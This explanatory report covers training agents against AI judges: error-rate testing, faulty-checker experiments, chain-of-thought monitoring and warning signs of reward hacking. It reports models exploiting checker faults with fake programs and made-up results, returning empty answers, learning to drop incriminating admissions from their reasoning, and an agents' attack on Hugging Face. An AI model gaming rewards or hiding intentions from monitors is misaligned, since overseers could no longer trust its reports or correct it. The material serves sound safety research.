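The number of failed runs needed to test a judge depends on how low its false positive rate has to be. On tasks with a 5% success rate, a judge with 83% recall can accept at most 1.9% of failed runs if its precision is to reach 70%. If it accepts none of 200 failed runs, its true false positive rate is probably below 1.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. But a judge with a true rate of 1% would usually accept at least one of the 200, which would push the upper end above 1.9%. To show that such a judge is good enough, the developer might need 1,000 failed runs. If the judge accepted 10 of them, the interval would be 0.5% to 1.8%.

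At 20 minutes per run, labelling 1,000 runs takes about 330 hours. Estimating recall requires a separate sample of successful runs, but 200 are enough to get within about 5 percentage points. People should label the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample has to include runs that the judge rejected.

If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the developer also has to choose a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses AI judges that rate runs from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. It sets each judge's threshold so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the held-out runs without hacking (a 5% false positive rate). It repeats this for every environment, because judges use different parts of the scale.

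The developer must test the judge on tasks that weren't used to write or improve its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the researchers adjusted using 15 code directories, until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, it matched only about 41% on the other 39. Different attempts at the same task should also all go in either the tuning set or the test set, because a judge tuned on one attempt at Ms Ito's booking has already been given the answer to the others.

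The developer should calculate error rates separately for short and long runs, because an overall average can hide a high error rate on one of them. For example, the 107 failures that the judge accepted in the first column of the table might include 30 of 500 failed short runs and 77 of 200 failed long runs. Its false positive rate would then be 6% on short runs and 38.5% on long ones. If the agent's runs grew longer during training, the judge would accept a larger share of failures even if nothing else changed.

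Finally, the developer should run the whole test more than once, and again after any change to the judge's model or software. Mohammadi reran the judge that was given only the request and the final reply, using the same model on newer software. It gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of the 400 runs, and its recall on faults not visible in the request or reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge that checked each step was more stable, giving the same verdict on 392 runs.

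### Errors that slow learning and errors that agents learn

Two judges with the same error rates can have very different effects on training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that knew the right answers. They then gave the checker deliberate faults:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on the model |
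|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Usually learns more slowly but reaches similar accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Learns more slowly but reaches similar accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Loses almost all its accuracy |

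Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The "Certainly" fault did little harm to the model's arithmetic, because the model just wrote "Certainly!" and then solved the problem. To exploit the "python" fault, the model began writing what looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. They take the attempts that contain the rewarded feature and average the advantages that correct verdicts would have given them:

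C = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

Suppose a judge accepts any report on Ms Ito's booking that quotes a confirmation number, even an invented one. Two of the agent's four attempts succeed, so correct verdicts would give advantages of 1, 1, -1 and -1. C is 0.33 if both successes and one failure quote a number, but -0.33 if one success and both failures do.

In the arithmetic experiments, common features with a positive C usually led to a plateau, because they occurred alongside good work. Common features with a negative C led to collapse. Rare features with a negative C tended to disappear, because the correct rewards discouraged them before the model could learn to use them.

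The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict how much damage it would do. One version accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were always too high or always too low.

Wrong rejections did less harm, even when extreme. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic. An agent might pick up similarly odd habits from a judge that rejects good runs for an irrelevant reason.

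### How much random error training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and reversed some of its test results at random. When they reversed the results of a whole group of attempts with probability p, the average advantage became

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

When rewards are reversed in 20% of groups, the learning signal is 60% of its normal strength. The model trained this way scored within one percentage point of one trained with correct rewards, although the confidence interval included losses of up to 2.9 points. Reversing rewards for individual attempts seemed to do more damage. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for reversing whole groups and 90.0% for correct rewards.

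Some models tolerate fewer wrong rewards than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model's training collapsed when only 30% were wrong. The type of random error also matters. Rad and colleagues compared two evaluators that both had a J of 0.3. The model trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and the one trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 without errors.

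### Training against AI judges

AI judges' mistakes are seldom random and often favour the agent. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same general pattern.

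Plesner and colleagues also replaced their code tests with AI judges that predicted whether each attempt would pass. The model scored 48.7% before training. Its best score during training was 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 90.0% with the real tests. The larger judge produced about 93% of the gain achieved with the real tests, and the smaller one about 53%. The researchers trained only once with each judge, so chance may account for some of the difference.

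A judge can also get worse as the model learns to satisfy it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge scored medical answers against rubrics. At first, the judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria for which it newly gave the model credit, and this share later rose to 65%. The share didn't rise with a stronger judge, but other judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The stronger judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric didn't cover everything that makes an answer good.

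In another experiment from the survey, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the model learned to give them. Researchers prevented these collapses by training the judge to reject the tricks they had found, but a new search found other tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time. A test before training should therefore include empty, irrelevant and incomplete answers, though the agent may still find a trick that the test missed.

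Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how evaluator errors affect long agent tasks. Agents trained on AI verdicts improved in the experiments by Cui and colleagues and in *VeriCUA*, but neither experiment introduced controlled errors to measure their effect. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, also describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem. One system it covers, WebRL, trains its reward model on the current agent's runs, so that the judge's training data includes new behaviour as it appears.

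Occasional checks with a more reliable evaluator can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for one training step in ten, models that had stopped improving recovered most of their lost progress. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it for every second step, and the models usually kept the rewarded habit alongside correct reasoning. Each step used 256 attempts. If people reviewed that many agent runs at 20 minutes each, one step would take about 85 hours.

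*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training tool-using agents, uses its main AI judge only to evaluate agents on held-out tasks, because calling it for every training run would be slow and add little. A smaller model can score runs during training. The toolkit can also choose the judge's instructions at random each time, so that the agent can't adapt to one wording, and it caps the score of any answer that shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved.

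### Whether the judge should read the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning often reveals things its actions don't, such as an intention to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that a GPT-4o monitor was much better at catching reward hacking by coding agents when it could read their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but basing rewards on it is risky.

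Suppose the agent attempts Ms Ito's booking four times and buys insurance every time. In one attempt, it writes in its reasoning that the user never asked for insurance. A judge that reads the reasoning fails that attempt, but misses the purchase in the other three and passes them. The average score is 0.75, so the attempt with the admission gets an advantage of -0.75 and each of the others gets 0.25. This trains the agent to leave out the admission but not to stop buying insurance, because it bought insurance in all four attempts.

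OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood also criticises Anthropic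 in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge also helps because judges often accept an agent's account of what it did. But the judge may then miss cheating that only the reasoning reveals. OpenAI handles this by having separate monitors read the reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that these monitors examine reasoning and tool use in all the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and alert people to problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that during training the company measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour.

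This separation works only if the alerts don't indirectly act as rewards. If a developer discards every run that the monitor flags, the agent trains only on runs whose reasoning wasn't flagged, which may also teach it to hide its intentions. It's safer to use an alert to find out what the agent did, then correct the environment or the judge so that the action itself loses reward. In Ms Ito's case, that means adding a check on the bill. The judge should still read the agent's closing message, because the user will rely on it.

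### Signs of trouble during training

The clearest warning is a judge's score that keeps rising while the success rate in human audits stays flat. These invented figures show how this might look for the judge with 83% recall:

| Training updates | Accepted by the judge, per 1,000 runs | Successes estimated by audit, per 1,000 runs | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 356 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 424 | 400 | 15% |
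| 200 | 560 | 410 | 37% |
| 300 | 710 | 400 | 63% |

The last column assumes that the judge's recall hasn't changed. In the first 100 updates, the judge's score rises because the agent is improving. After that, the agent gets better only at satisfying the judge. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would think training was going well throughout.

An audit needs enough runs for its estimates to be precise. With 100 randomly chosen runs, an estimated success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 400 runs it's about 5. The auditors also need a fixed rule for handling runs in which the agent cheated, because METR found that the choice of rule can change the results greatly.

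AI auditors can examine more runs than people can. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge identified all six training runs in which the model had learned to exploit it. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking on programming-contest problems, GPT-5 had one false positive on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case. According to the paper, such cheating is likely to be harder to detect in larger codebases. It may be harder still to detect in long agent runs.

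Several other changes deserve a closer look:

- The judge starts accepting nearly every attempt. In Egashira and colleagues' tests with near misses, this happened within about 50 steps and left the model with almost nothing to learn from.
- Closing messages become longer or more alike, although the agent's actions haven't improved.
- The judge's verdicts increasingly disagree with a database check, or with a second judge that plays no part in training.
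- Accuracy falls on a fixed set of held-out tasks while the reward on training tasks goes up.

Developers can use these signs to decide which runs to audit first, but none of them proves that the agent is exploiting the judge. For example, closing messages may become more alike because the agent has learned a good format.

If the audit shows that the judge is accepting a new kind of failure, the developer should stop training and return to a saved version of the agent from before the problem began. Repairing the judge and continuing may not be enough, because the agent can keep a bad behavior even after it stops earning a reward. The developer should then add the new failures to the judge's test set, along with fresh examples that nobody used to repair the judge.
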